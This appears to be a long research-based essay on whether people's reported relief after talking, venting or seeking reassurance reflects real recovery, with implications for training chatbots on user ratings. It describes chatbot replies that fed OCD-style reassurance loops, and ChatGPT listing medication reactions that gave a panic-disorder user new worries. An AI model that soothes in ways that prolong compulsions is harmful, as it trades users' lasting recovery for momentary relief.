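Outside work, people can earn goodwill by looking happier than they feel. Bahl and Ouimet (2022), in *Smiling won't make you feel better*, recruited 164 women, mostly students, to get to know a man they had never met. The researchers had trained him to be aloof, and they randomly assigned each woman to smile as often as she could, keep a straight face, or behave naturally.

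The conversation made all three groups feel worse, and the groups didn't differ in mood, anxiety, sweating or memory of what the man had said. But five students who watched the videos without knowing the purpose of the study rated the smiling women as friendlier, warmer and more likeable than the women who behaved naturally, and rated the straight-faced women lowest. With about 50 women in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect on mood, and the ratings came from the students rather than the man in the room. Still, the ratings suggest that looking happy brings a social reward even when it doesn't make people feel better. Because the researchers told the women what to do, the experiment can't show whether people learn to smile more to get that reward.

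Appearing calm but blank did not earn the same reward. This may also be true in text, where "thanks, that really helps" is likely to please a reader more than a flat "ok". If so, people who mask distress to please others will tend to add cheerfulness, and sentiment software will score them better than people who just say less.

### How power changes the effect

In *Expressive Suppression Within Task-Oriented Dyads*, Balzarotti, Cesana and colleagues (2020) asked whether hiding emotion is harder on people with less power. They had 44 pairs of strangers solve puzzles for chocolates. In half the pairs, one person was the manager, who had the final say on the answers and divided the chocolates, and the other was the subordinate. In the rest, the two were equals. In half the pairs of each type, the researchers secretly told one person to hide all emotion. In unequal pairs, this was always the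 subordinate. The table gives average ratings afterwards.

| Role | Instruction | Negative emotion | Feeling inauthentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | Hide emotion | 2.23 | 3.17 |
| Subordinate | None | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| Equal | Hide emotion | 1.70 | 2.33 |
| Equal | None | 1.61 | 1.44 |

Subordinates felt worse than equals both when they hid their emotions and when they could express them freely, so much of the difference probably came from being a subordinate. Subordinates who hid their emotions didn't reliably feel worse than those who could express them, though with about 11 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large effect. Hiding emotion did make subordinates feel much less authentic. Their managers also enjoyed the task less and felt less rapport with them.

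Balzarotti and colleagues also cite a study of daily life in which people hid their emotions more often when they felt low in a hierarchy. Few users are likely to see a chatbot as their superior, which is one reason to expect them to mask distress less with a chatbot than with a boss.

### Software that scores smiles or softens voices

Some companies now use software to enforce display rules. In 2024 the Japanese supermarket chain Aeon introduced a system called Mr Smile that scores shop workers' expressions, voices and greetings. Aeon reported that service attitude had improved by up to 1.6 times in a three-month trial. Staff could have raised that figure by surface acting, because it measures what they displayed.

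Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. But merely detecting a smile isn't emotion recognition under the Act, so software that only counts smiles may remain legal, even though it reveals no more about how workers feel than the banned software does.

Other software changes what the worker hears. SoftBank (2024), a Japanese telecommunications company, said it was developing an "emotion canceling" system to make angry callers sound calmer. SoftBank (2026) announced the commercial launch of the product, SoftVoice, on 2 February 2026, ahead of a legal duty for Japanese companies to protect staff from abusive customers. SoftVoice changes the caller's tone but not the words. The developers trained it on 60,000 hours of recorded speech, and it reduced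 the mental burden on staff by more than 30% in pilot trials, according to Asia News Network's *Japan’s SoftBank launches AI service for call centres*.

SoftVoice makes a caller sound less distressed without the caller learning to mask it. The worker may well benefit, because a calmer voice is easier to listen to for eight hours. The caller is as angry as before and has the same faulty bill. The trial result is about the staff's burden, so it doesn't show whether callers' problems get solved as often when their anger is harder to hear. That anger may come from automation. The Korea Times' *When AI fails* (2026) describes customers who take out their frustration with AI on human agents.

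### When the listener is not a boss

Call-centre workers may lose their jobs if they stop sounding friendly, but the student can close the chat. The student also doesn't have to keep up a false rating of 3 for a whole shift, so the research on exhaustion is of little use for judging the harm of typing one. The comparison with chatbot users depends on whether a listener's reactions can teach people to hide distress when they aren't paid to.

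Research on children suggests that people can learn to mask distress. In a 1986 experiment, the psychologist Pamela Cole gave three- and four-year-old girls a disappointing prize. They smiled when the experimenter was there but showed their disappointment when they were alone. Ten years later, Janice Zeman and Judy Garber asked schoolchildren when they would hide anger, sadness or pain. The children said they hid these feelings more from other children than from their parents, mainly because they expected a bad reaction.

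Parents' attitudes seem to matter too. In a 1991 study by Nancy Eisenberg and colleagues, children watched a film designed to arouse sympathy. Boys whose mothers stressed controlling sadness and anxiety showed distress in their faces and bodies but reported little of it. This resembles the student's false 3, because the boys masked their distress in what they reported. But the study is correlational. Parents may stress self-control because a child is easily upset, and parents and children share genes as well as a home. Parents also have more power over a young child than most bosses have over staff.

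Adults respond to much weaker signals. In interviews with hospital patients around 1960, the psychologists Kurt Salzinger and Stephanie Pisoni murmured agreement, such as "mm-hm", whenever a patient mentioned a feeling of their own. Patients then mentioned their feelings more often than when the interviewer didn't react. Critics of this kind of research argued that people had worked out what the interviewer wanted and gone along with it. Even if that's true, a developer would be just as misled by a distress score that fell because users were being obliging. However, the interviews didn't test whether discouraging people from talking about their feelings makes them claim to feel better than they do.

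Some people learned as children to hide disappointment. A chatbot can prompt that habit in far less time than it would take to teach it. Training could then favour the replies that best prompt it, even if no user's habits change during a conversation.

People may also hide negative reactions from machines. In 1999 Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney reported that people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. Those computers were far simpler than a chatbot that sounds sympathetic. But people were rating the machine, as they do with a thumbs-up, not their own mood.

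Other evidence suggests that people are more open with machines. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues had a virtual interviewer ask people about themselves. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid to disclose personal information, and showed sadness more intensely, than those who believed a person was controlling it. The student may therefore be more honest with a chatbot than with a counsellor at first. But the experiment didn't test what happens over weeks of conversations in which the chatbot always answers a distress rating of 8 with a paragraph of helpline numbers and a 3 with a warm good night.

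## Whether feeling better after talking means recovery

A student can sincerely report relief to a chatbot after talking about the landlord's email, but their score will be misleading if the relief doesn't last. Emotional recovery is a lasting fall in the emotion that an event or its memory evokes. Most people expect talking to produce something like it. *Social Sharing of Emotion, Emotional Recovery, and Interpersonal Aspects* (Zech, Rimé and Nils, 2004) reports a survey of 1,024 laypeople in which 89% agreed that talking about an emotional experience brings relief, and almost nobody disagreed.

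### Venting anger

The best-known version of this belief is the catharsis hypothesis. In the 1890s Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud argued that people who have been hurt need to discharge the emotion, for instance through revenge. Later writers compared anger to pressure in a sealed container, which eventually bursts unless some is released. If they were right, venting, or expressing an emotion freely to get rid of it, should leave people calmer.

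Bushman (2002), in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?*, tested this on 600 students. Each wrote a paragraph about abortion and got it back with very low marks and a note from a fictitious reader calling it one of the worst essays they had ever seen. Bushman then randomly assigned the students to three groups of 200. One group hit a punching bag while thinking about the reader, with a photograph of the supposed reader on a screen. Another hit the bag while thinking about getting fit. The third sat quietly for two minutes. The students rated 15 words such as "furious" from 1 to 5, for a total between 15 and 75, and had a chance to blast the reader with loud noise.

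| Activity | Anger | Aggression (standardized noise score) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the bag, thinking about the reader | 29.78 | 0.21 |
| Hit the bag, thinking about fitness | 27.32 | 0.01 |
| Sat quietly | 26.25 | −0.21 |

Students who hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them ended up angrier than those who sat quietly, by 0.31 standard deviations. The difference is modest, but catharsis theory predicts that venting would leave them less angry. Bushman concluded that venting feeds anger. However, the students rated their anger only once, afterwards, so the experiment can't show that anybody became angrier than before. The main problem seems to have been dwelling on the insult, since students who hit the bag while thinking about fitness were not reliably angrier than those who sat quietly.

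Kjærvik and Bushman (2024), in *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal*, combined 154 studies of 10,189 people. Activities that calm the body, such as meditation and relaxation, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations (95% interval 0.43 to 0.82). Activities that arouse the body had no overall effect (a reduction of 0.02, with an interval from a reduction of 0.13 to an increase of 0.09). Punching or kicking an object reduced anger by 0.13, but this estimate came from only seven results and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pooled evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that physical venting is useless than for the claim that it makes people angrier. The calming activities also did much less for people whom researchers had provoked beforehand (a reduction of 0.22, just short of statistical significance).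 Because the review covers exercise and relaxation, it provides little evidence about typing out a grievance.

### Talking about an upsetting event

People talk about 80 to 95% of the events that stir their emotions, usually more than once and with several people. The psychologist Bernard Rimé calls this the social sharing of emotion. If sharing brought recovery, the events people had discussed most should later upset them least. Zech and colleagues describe many questionnaire and diary studies that looked for this pattern and generally didn't find it. Events that people had kept secret were as upsetting to remember as events they had shared.

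But people choose what to talk about, and may talk most about whatever is hardest to get over. Zech and Rimé therefore assigned the topic in two experiments, reported in *Is talking about an emotional experience helpful?* (2005). Zech's doctoral thesis, *The Effects of the Communication of Emotional Experiences* (2000), gives detailed figures for experiments with the same designs.

In the larger study, 256 people picked a recent bad event that they had not got over and rated how strongly they still felt about it, from 0 to 10. Most then had a half-hour interview with a psychology student. Some talked about that event, some about a different emotional event, and some about trivial matters such as the last film they had seen. A fourth group had no interview. Everyone rated the original event again three days later.

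| Topic of the interview | Emotion before | Emotion three days later |
|---|---|---|
| The event they had rated | 4.75 | 4.21 |
| A different emotional event | 4.75 | 4.35 |
| Trivial matters | 4.40 | 4.25 |
| No interview | 5.00 | 4.73 |

The emotion faded a little in all four groups, and the groups didn't reliably differ. Yet people who had talked about an emotional event, whichever event it was, rated the session as more useful and more relieving than the others did. The relief these people reported had almost no correlation with how much the emotion had faded (−0.02) and a modest one with their belief that talking helps (0.25 to 0.29).

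In the smaller experiment, 51 people talked for 20 minutes about the feelings involved in the most upsetting event of their lives, the facts of that event, or something trivial. A week later, emotional intensity had fallen by 2 points in the first group, 2.25 in the second and about 1.1 in the third. Zech treated this as no effect because the differences could easily be due to chance. But an experiment with 17 people per group will often miss a real effect of moderate size. Together, the two experiments make a large benefit from a single conversation unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one.

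People may have felt helped because they gained something the questionnaires didn't cover, such as a sense that somebody understood them. They may also have credited the conversation with a recovery that was happening anyway. Someone who talks on Monday and feels better by Thursday can't know how they would have felt on Thursday if they hadn't talked. A developer who waits three days before asking users whether a chat helped will have the same problem, and will need a comparison group to solve it.

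### Comforting listeners and listeners who help people rethink

Rimé explains these results by proposing that an emotion keeps coming back as long as the thoughts behind it stay the same. A student who retells the story of the email while still believing that eviction is days away feels the same dread again. A kind listener soothes that dread for a few hours. To reduce it for longer, the listener has to help the student reappraise the situation and change that belief.

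Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, tested this. Eighty-nine psychology students each brought a friend, partner or sibling. The guest watched a harrowing film of nine and a half minutes about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps, then discussed it with the student for five to ten minutes. Nils and Rimé had secretly told half the students to show sympathy and the other half to stay emotionally neutral. Within each half, some were also told to offer a more hopeful view, for example that such footage had helped to close the cattle markets in the film, while the rest gave no opinion. Two days later the guests watched the film again.

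| What guests rated | Sympathetic or neutral listener | Hopeful view or no opinion |
|---|---|---|
| How upset they were after the talk (1 to 10) | 7.01 or 6.23 | 6.17 or 7.10 |
| How upset they were after the second viewing (1 to 10) | No reliable difference | 5.70 or 7.08 |
| How much the talk had helped (1 to 7, two days later) | 4.51 or 3.96 | No reliable difference |

Only the hopeful view made the film less upsetting two days later. Sympathy left people slightly more upset at first. It also made them feel closer to the listener and less lonely, but these social benefits had gone by the second session. People tended to say the sympathetic conversations had helped them more, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they gave no extra credit to the conversations that offered the hopeful view.

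For developers, these results make some kinds of self-report look better than others. A thumbs-up is much like asking whether the talk helped, and in this experiment comfort scored better on that question. When people were asked how upset they were, their answers identified the more effective listeners both times. This is some support for training on reported feelings, provided the chatbot asks about the feeling and not about itself.

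The ratings may overstate recovery, though, because a guest whose friend had just insisted on the bright side may have felt obliged to sound less upset than they were. The distress also came from a film about other people's suffering, which differs from a continuing problem of one's own, such as debt. Sympathy and rethinking had independent effects, so a listener or a chatbot can offer both.

Other laboratory results are mixed. Nils and Rimé describe an experiment by Stephen Lepore and colleagues in which people who talked to someone who challenged their view of a film recovered better than people who didn't talk, but people who talked to a supportive listener did not. In two earlier experiments, however, people who simply talked about a film reacted better to a second viewing than people who had kept silent. Talking alone may sometimes be enough when the event is a short film.

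### Going over the same problem with a friend

Research on adolescents gives reason for caution about assuming that many conversations about the same problem will help more than one, which usually does little. In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term co-rumination for going over problems and bad feelings with someone again and again. She surveyed 608 American pupils between third and ninth grade. Those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships, but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Girls reported doing it more than boys.

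Unhappy teenagers have more to discuss, so a single survey can't show that talking harmed them. In 2007, Rose and two colleagues reported on 813 young people they had surveyed twice, six months apart. Co-rumination predicted a later rise in depression and anxiety among girls, and closer friendships among both girls and boys. Symptoms also predicted more co-rumination later, which suggests that the two reinforce each other.

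*Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks* cites evidence that an adolescent's co-rumination can worsen a best friend's symptoms as well as their own. Support itself seems to have mixed effects. *Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence* reports that in pairs of friends with relatively many depressive symptoms, more support was associated with a relative increase in symptoms over time. Co-rumination is a plausible explanation, but the researchers had not tested it.

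How friends discuss a problem appears to matter more than how long they talk. *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination* describes research in which mood worsened during these conversations, particularly when neither friend tried to turn to a distraction or a solution. In a sample of 313 young people aged 9 to 17, passively dwelling on problems together predicted more depressive symptoms in girls, while trying to understand the problems together predicted fewer. Trying to understand problems together was also associated with better friendships among both girls and boys. Co-rumination may even protect some people. In *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, young adolescents who co-ruminated more showed a weaker link between social anxiety and depression.

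A chatbot has no mood of its own to worsen, so half of the loop is missing. But it also never gets bored, runs late or says that it has heard all this before, and those interruptions may be part of what stops two friends from going round in circles. An engagement metric would score the circling as success. Zech and colleagues found that people feel a stronger need to talk about events they haven't recovered from, so a student who comes back every night to discuss the landlord may well be showing that the earlier conversations didn't work. (Asking over and over to be told that eviction won't happen is a related habit, but has a research literature of its own.)

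### Debriefing after trauma

The gap between satisfaction and recovery has had practical consequences. In the 1980s and 1990s, emergency services and hospitals widely adopted psychological debriefing, a session held soon after a disaster, assault or accident. Participants describe what happened, what they thought and what the worst part was, which is meant to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder.

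Zech and colleagues summarize the trials of debriefing. In a 1998 review of six randomized studies, two found that it helped, two found no difference and two found harm. A stricter meta-analysis in 2002 concluded that it had "no efficacy in reducing symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder" and might make matters worse. But in surveys, the vast majority of victims and professionals called it useful.

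In one of the trials with a bad result, published in 1997, Jonathan Bisson and colleagues studied 133 people in hospital with burns. Half had a single debriefing session, alone or with a partner, and half had none. Among the patients the team could interview thirteen months later, 26% of those debriefed had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 9% of the others. The debriefed patients happened to have worse burns and more distress at the start, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, the results show little or no sign that the session helped.

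The surveys and the trials mostly involved different people, so they don't prove that the same person can be both grateful and no better. A Dutch study of police officers, published by Ingrid Carlier and colleagues in 2000, comes closer. Officers who went through debriefing were highly satisfied with it, but six months after the traumatic event they had no fewer symptoms than officers who had not been debriefed. Carlier's team didn't assign officers at random, and those who accepted debriefing may have been more shaken, but a police force that judged the programme by its feedback forms would still have kept it.

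### Expressive writing and the value of comfort

The strongest evidence that putting feelings into words helps comes from people who do it alone. In the method James Pennebaker developed in the 1980s, participants write about their deepest thoughts and feelings about a trauma for 15 to 30 minutes on several days, while a control group writes about trivial topics. In an early experiment by Pennebaker and Sandra Beall, participants who wrote about both the facts and their feelings later made fewer visits to the student health centre for illness, but those who wrote only about the facts did not benefit.

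Estimates of the benefit have shrunk as the evidence has grown. In 1998 Joshua Smyth pooled 13 writing experiments and found an average effect of 0.47 standard deviations. In 2006 Joanne Frattaroli pooled 146 and found a correlation of 0.075, or about 0.15 standard deviations, which is the same size as the benefit from showing therapists their patients' progress scores. That is still useful for an hour of writing, which is free. But Zech notes that people in several of these experiments felt worse just after writing, which a mood score would register.

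One result suggests that expressive writing does not work by draining the emotion from a memory. Greenberg, Wortman and Stone (1996), in *Emotional Expression and Physical Health*, asked college women who had been through a trauma to write about it, about an imaginary trauma, or about something trivial. Zech and colleagues report that a single half-hour session reduced later visits to the health centre whether the trauma was real or imagined. The women who wrote about an imaginary trauma could not have been recovering from that event, so the writers must have gained something more general, perhaps practice in handling strong feelings. Writing may also prompt people to seek out company afterwards.

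Comfort is worth having even if it doesn't lead to recovery, especially for someone whose mother has just died. Comfort from a friend or relative can also lead to practical help later. If a student worried about rent talks with their sister until two in the morning, the two may grow closer, and the sister now knows about the rent. The student may also grow closer to a chatbot, but it won't lend them money or notice the next week that they look thin.

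### Venting to a chatbot

In 2018 Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner had 98 people chat online about either their feelings or plain facts. Half believed they were talking to a person and half to a chatbot, although a person wrote all the replies. People who discussed their feelings were in a better state afterward than those who discussed facts, and they benefited about equally whether they believed their partner was a person or a chatbot. So believing that no human is listening doesn't seem to reduce the immediate relief. Because the replies were human, the experiment didn't test the effect of a chatbot's own replies.

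In a 2025 study of about 150 people, Meilan Hu and colleagues in Singapore compared venting to a real AI system with writing in a journal. Venting to the AI reduced anger, frustration and fear more, but it didn't leave people feeling better supported or less lonely. This is a demanding comparison, because journal-writing has some benefit of its own. The result also reverses part of what Nils and Rimé found, since their sympathetic listeners reduced loneliness but not distress. A chatbot that asks questions and suggests other ways to see a problem may be helping people rethink it, as some listeners do, in which case "venting" is a poor name for these conversations.

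Neither experiment measured recovery, because both teams recorded how people felt around the time of the conversation and didn't bring them back days later to face the upsetting event again. Longer chatbot trials follow people for weeks, but they generally track overall mood or symptoms instead of the emotion attached to one event. Nils and Rimé's method would be easy to adapt. Researchers could randomly assign students with a worrying letter to a comforting chatbot, one that also helps them rethink, or no chatbot, then ask them two days later to read the letter again and rate how upset it makes them.

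## Whether the relief from reassurance lasts

Someone who talks about a fear often wants to hear that it won't come true. Asking for this repeatedly is called reassurance-seeking, and researchers have studied it most closely in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have unwanted, distressing thoughts (obsessions) and try to relieve the distress with repeated acts (compulsions), such as washing, checking or asking for reassurance.

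### One evening of asking

Suppose the hardship fund has paid the student's arrears, but the student now worries that they got a figure wrong on the form and that the university will accuse them of fraud. They have checked the figures and found no mistake. At seven in the evening they ask the chatbot, which tells them, correctly, that an honest mistake isn't fraud. They feel better, but then they wonder whether they described the form properly, so they ask again in more detail. The ratings below are invented.

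| Time | Distress before asking | Distress after the reply | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.00 pm | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 8.30 pm | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9.30 pm | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 10.10 pm | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 10.35 pm | 9 | 4 | 5 |

Every reply lowers the student's distress, and the last one lowers it most, but the student asks sooner each time and feels worse before each question. If distress climbs steadily between replies, it averages 4 in the first gap and 6.5 in the last. A developer who rewards the chatbot for the drop after each reply would still conclude that it was improving. The first and last ratings of the evening, 5 and 4, also show a small improvement, but only if no one takes another rating at midnight.

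Doubt makes the student anxious, so they ask for reassurance, feel relief, and then doubt more strongly. The relief reinforces asking, and the falling distress score reinforces the chatbot's soothing replies. The relief also keeps the student from discovering that the feared outcome wouldn't have happened anyway, as *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* points out. Without an answer, their distress might have climbed to 7 by half past seven and faded to 2 by ten. Because they asked, they credit the chatbot with the relief.

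In *Understanding and treating obsessive–compulsive disorder*, Salkovskis (1999) adds that people with OCD tend to read an unwanted thought as a sign that they may be responsible for harm. Asking someone else for reassurance spreads the responsibility. If the chatbot has approved the form, a mistake would no longer feel like the student's fault alone, at least until the student doubts that the chatbot had all the facts.

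### Experiments on checking and neutralizing

In the 1950s and early 1960s, most clinicians thought it was dangerous to interrupt a compulsion, because psychoanalytic theory held that compulsions protected patients from psychosis. Salkovskis describes the experiments by Jack Rachman and colleagues that helped to change this. In 1976 they put 12 people who checked compulsively into situations that provoked the urge to check. The patients' anxiety fell immediately when they checked straight away, and fell by a similar amount over an hour when they didn't check.

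In a related study in patients' homes, the same kind of situation caused patients much less discomfort while the experimenter was present, perhaps because they felt that someone else shared the responsibility. A person who always has a chatbot open might likewise never face the doubt alone.

Later experiments tested whether giving in to the urge makes the next occasion worse. In *Effects of neutralizing on intrusive thoughts*, Salkovskis, Westbrook and colleagues studied people without OCD who often had intrusive thoughts and neutralized them, meaning they did or thought something to cancel the thought or put it right. Everyone listened to repeated recordings of one of their own intrusive thoughts. The researchers randomly assigned some people to neutralize the thought and others to distract themselves, then played the recordings again and asked everyone to do neither. During the second playback,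 people who had neutralized felt more discomfort and had stronger urges to neutralize than those who had distracted themselves.

A 2003 experiment used the same design with 29 people who had OCD. In the first phase, discomfort fell more in those who neutralized than in those who distracted themselves, but in the second phase the neutralizers felt worse. A developer who saw only the first phase would have wrongly favored neutralizing. Neither experiment had a group that just listened, so some of the later difference may have arisen because distraction helped. Neither tested answers from another person.

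In a survey of 153 people with OCD, 50 with panic disorder and 52 with neither, both patient groups remembered feeling relief after reassurance, followed by a return of the discomfort and of the urge to ask. The healthy group reported no significant return. The answers came from memory, and people who believe reassurance is bad for them may remember it that way. Still, the answers suggest that reassurance has a different effect on people who already have an anxiety problem.

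### A treatment that raises distress first

Rachman's experiments provided a basis for exposure and response prevention, in which patients deliberately face whatever triggers an obsession and hold back from the compulsion. The student might check another form once, send it, and not ask anyone about it. Their distress would rise that evening. A therapist would normally start with something easier and repeat each step until the patient could tolerate it.

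Psychologists used to explain the benefit mainly as habituation, meaning that fear fades when people stay with its trigger. Many now favour an inhibitory learning account, in which the old fear remains but the patient forms a competing memory of having faced the trigger without disaster. This learning depends on the gap between what the patient predicted and what happened. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) argue in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* that reassurance can undermine it by settling the doubt before the patient sees what happens.

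In 2005 Edna Foa and colleagues published a trial that randomly assigned 122 adults with OCD to exposure and response prevention, the drug clomipramine, both, or a placebo. After 12 weeks, independent assessors judged that 62% of those assigned to exposure had responded, compared with 42% on the drug alone and 8% on the placebo. The combination had a 70% response rate, not reliably higher than exposure alone. The trial tested a whole course of treatment with a skilled therapist, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from patients going without reassurance. But it does show that a treatment that deliberately causes distress can leave many people better off weeks later. A chatbot that helped someone through one of these exercises would probably score poorly if it were judged by the person's distress that evening.

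### Friends and relatives who keep answering

Reassurance-seeking also appears in theories of depression. In 1976 the psychologist James Coyne proposed that depressed people ask others whether they really care, doubt the answer, and ask again until the others lose patience. According to *Hello Darkness, My Old Friend*, they doubt whether the comfort is genuine. Friends' irritation then gives the person a real reason to feel unwanted. Thomas Joiner and colleagues developed the idea in the 1990s. In one of their studies, roommates were more likely to reject mildly depressed male students if the students had low self-esteem and asked for a lot of reassurance.

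The theory's link between reassurance-seeking and depression has more support than its link between reassurance-seeking and rejection. *Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection* (2008) pooled 38 studies of 6,973 people and found a correlation of 0.32 between reassurance-seeking and depression measured at the same time. Wakeling, Stukas and colleagues (2020) found a similar correlation, 0.33, in a larger set of studies. In the 2008 paper, the correlation between reassurance-seeking and rejection was only 0.14, and it was stronger when the people seeking reassurance reported the rejection than when others did. Some of them may have felt more rejected than they were. Depression could also cause people to seek reassurance.

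Effects differ between couples too. *The Contribution of Attachment Styles and Reassurance Seeking to Trust* (Evraire, Dozois and Wilde, 2022), a daily diary study, found that women who were anxious about closeness trusted their partners less the day after seeking more reassurance. When men who usually avoided closeness sought reassurance, their partners trusted them more the next day. For those men, asking may have been a step towards confiding.

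In OCD, researchers call it family accommodation when relatives answer repeated questions, take part in compulsions or help someone avoid what they fear. Clara Strauss and colleagues pooled 14 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.35 between accommodation and symptom severity. Relatives probably accommodate more when someone is very ill, so this doesn't show that accommodation made anyone worse. A trial that Eli Lebowitz and colleagues published in 2020 comes closer to testing cause and effect. They randomly assigned 124 children with anxiety disorders either to therapy or to a programme for their parents alone, which taught parents to accommodate less and to express sympathy and confidence. The children did about as well either way. But the trial had no untreated group, and because parents also learned to be supportive, it can't isolate the effect of accommodating less.

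Simply refusing to give reassurance can go badly. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, compare it to turning off the water for someone who washes compulsively. Relatives have told researchers that giving reassurance calms them too, prevents rows and lets everyone leave the house. Therapists also find it hard to refuse. For *Therapists' beliefs about excessive reassurance seeking and helping manage it*, Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2023) surveyed 177 practising therapists and 20 international experts, and the experts reported less difficulty holding back. An inexperienced therapist can spend a whole session telling a patient how unlikely the feared event is.

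### What happens when a chatbot answers

Relatives who give reassurance get tired, hesitate or go to bed, and Zaboski and colleagues argue that a chatbot removes these limits. It answers at once and in detail, and a user can rephrase the question until the reply fits the doubt exactly. It also can't reliably take part in a treatment plan, since a patient who has told it to refuse reassurance can open a new session. Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with what people learn in exposure therapy.

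Existing studies cover parts of this question. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for OCD. Thirty-one described compulsions involving AI, in which people asked for reassurance, confessed to things, or had a chatbot make decisions for them. One person said their friends probably thought they had recovered, when in fact they had started sending their fears to ChatGPT. Another found ChatGPT harder to give up than web searches because it dealt with the specifics of their worry. But one wrote that reassurance from AI always got them out of a spiral, and another wrote that ChatGPT had begun refusing to reassure them.

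These posts show that people use chatbots in this way and that some want to stop. They can't show how common this is, because people who post about AI on an OCD forum are more likely than others to have noticed a problem. Barkhuff also chose the posts by searching for keywords and coded them alone. The few writers who said their anxiety had grown may already have been getting worse.

An audit with simulated users gives a more favourable picture. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a language model played users who each had one of five vulnerabilities, including OCD, and one of six aims, including reassurance. It held 810 conversations with nine chatbots, none newer than 2025. Another model scored how concerning the chatbots' behaviour was, from 1 to 10. The average score was lowest for OCD among the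 vulnerabilities and for reassurance among the aims.

Chatbots may handle such requests fairly well, or the method may miss most of the harm. Each conversation stopped after at most ten exchanges, whereas the reassurance cycle can run for days, and the simulated user had no anxiety that could return the next morning. As part of the clinical validation, 27 clinicians rated 488 exchanges. Their ratings correlated slightly better with the model's (0.49) than with each other's (0.41). This supports using the model to judge replies, but nobody followed patients to see how the replies affected them.

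The audit is more informative about how a conversation develops. Scores rose as conversations went on, though more slowly for OCD than for psychosis or mania. Weilnhammer and colleagues also replaced single replies that had reached a score of 7 with safer ones and let the conversations continue. Concern over the next five exchanges was 0.41 points lower on average than without the change, which is a small effect, though only one reply had been changed in each conversation.

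Only a long record of one person's life can show what happens between conversations. *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) examines three years of ChatGPT use by Pan, who has panic disorder, covering 43 episodes and 792 replies. In one episode, Pan measured his blood pressure more than 30 times in half an hour and felt safe when it was "finally" 125/79. ChatGPT first reassured him, then identified the pattern and told him to stop measuring. The record doesn't show whether he did. On another occasion, ChatGPT gave him a rule for when to stop monitoring, and he immediately asked whether his blood pressure was stable now.

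ChatGPT mainly reassured him in 114 replies and mainly tried to interrupt his checking in 97. But some of its information started new worries. When he had taken prescribed medication and his panic was easing, ChatGPT listed serious reactions to the medication, which gave him more bodily signs to watch. Over the three years, his full panic attacks became much rarer and he phoned friends and family less during attacks. He was also seeing a counsellor and taking medication for much of that time, so we can't tell from the record what ChatGPT contributed. Pan coded all the material himself, and ChatGPT changed repeatedly during that period.

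### When one answer is enough

An answer can also end a worry for good. The student who learned that eviction takes months had been wrong about a fact, and once they knew it they had no reason to keep asking. Pan and colleagues describe something similar. During one attack Pan feared that numb hands and feet meant a stroke, and ChatGPT explained that rapid breathing can cause this. Later he met the same sensation more calmly, and he doesn't recall it troubling him after autumn 2025. (The same conversation also mentioned breathing into a paper bag, which current guidance advises against.)

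It is rarely possible to tell from one question whether someone wants information or reassurance, so a chatbot can reasonably give a true, complete answer the first time. If the student comes back with a new letter, they have a new question, but if they ask the same thing in different words, at shorter intervals and with higher distress each time, more certainty is unlikely to help. Zaboski and colleagues suggest asking how the person knew when to stop. Someone using a chatbot for a task stops when the task is finished, while someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right. They haven't yet tested this proposal. To apply it, a chatbot would also need to remember earlier conversations, and it would still have no record of the student asking a sister the same thing at lunch.

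Once a chatbot detects the pattern, it can offer support instead of answering again or refusing. Halldorsson and Salkovskis distinguish reassurance, which aims to make someone certain they are safe, from support, which gives them "encouragement, confidence or assistance to cope with feelings of distress." The chatbot could say that it answered this question at seven, that nothing has changed since, and that the doubt is clearly hard to bear, then offer to keep the student company for half an hour while they leave the form alone. Support may not suit everyone. In interviews with 20 patients, those with OCD could describe seeking support, but none of those with health anxiety said they did.

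The chatbot could also be wrong to treat repeated questions as compulsive. A psychiatrist whom Pan and colleagues consulted stressed that anyone recommending this kind of support more widely should first consider age, existing illnesses and especially the risk of heart disease. A person who keeps asking about chest pain may be having a heart attack, and dismissing their questions would repeat the error of clinicians who discounted their patients' pain. The chatbot should therefore check for new symptoms or events before it declines to answer again, even though a few of those checks will give an anxious person something else to worry about.

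## Whether software can read distress from what people write

A chatbot needs some estimate of a student's distress to detect that they are getting more anxious as they keep asking the same question. It could ask the student to rate their distress every time, but that would be tiresome, and the student might understate it to be polite. Software that estimates distress from the student's messages would avoid both problems.

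### Three ways of scoring text

The simplest method counts words. The World Happiness Report (2022) describes emotion dictionaries, lists of words that usually go with a particular emotion. The program psychologists use most, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), calculates the share of a text's words in each of its categories. Suppose the student writes, "Great, another email from the landlord. I'm not happy, but I'm fine." A list of positive words that includes "great", "happy" and "fine" would match 3 of the 12 words, so the message would look cheerful. Anyone can check how the program calculated the score, but the score doesn't account for irony or the word "not".

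Trained classifiers learn from labelled texts. They learn to predict what writers report feeling if the writers labelled their own texts, or what readers think the writers felt if readers did the labelling. Readers' labels are much easier to get, because a developer can pay people to label old posts by strangers.

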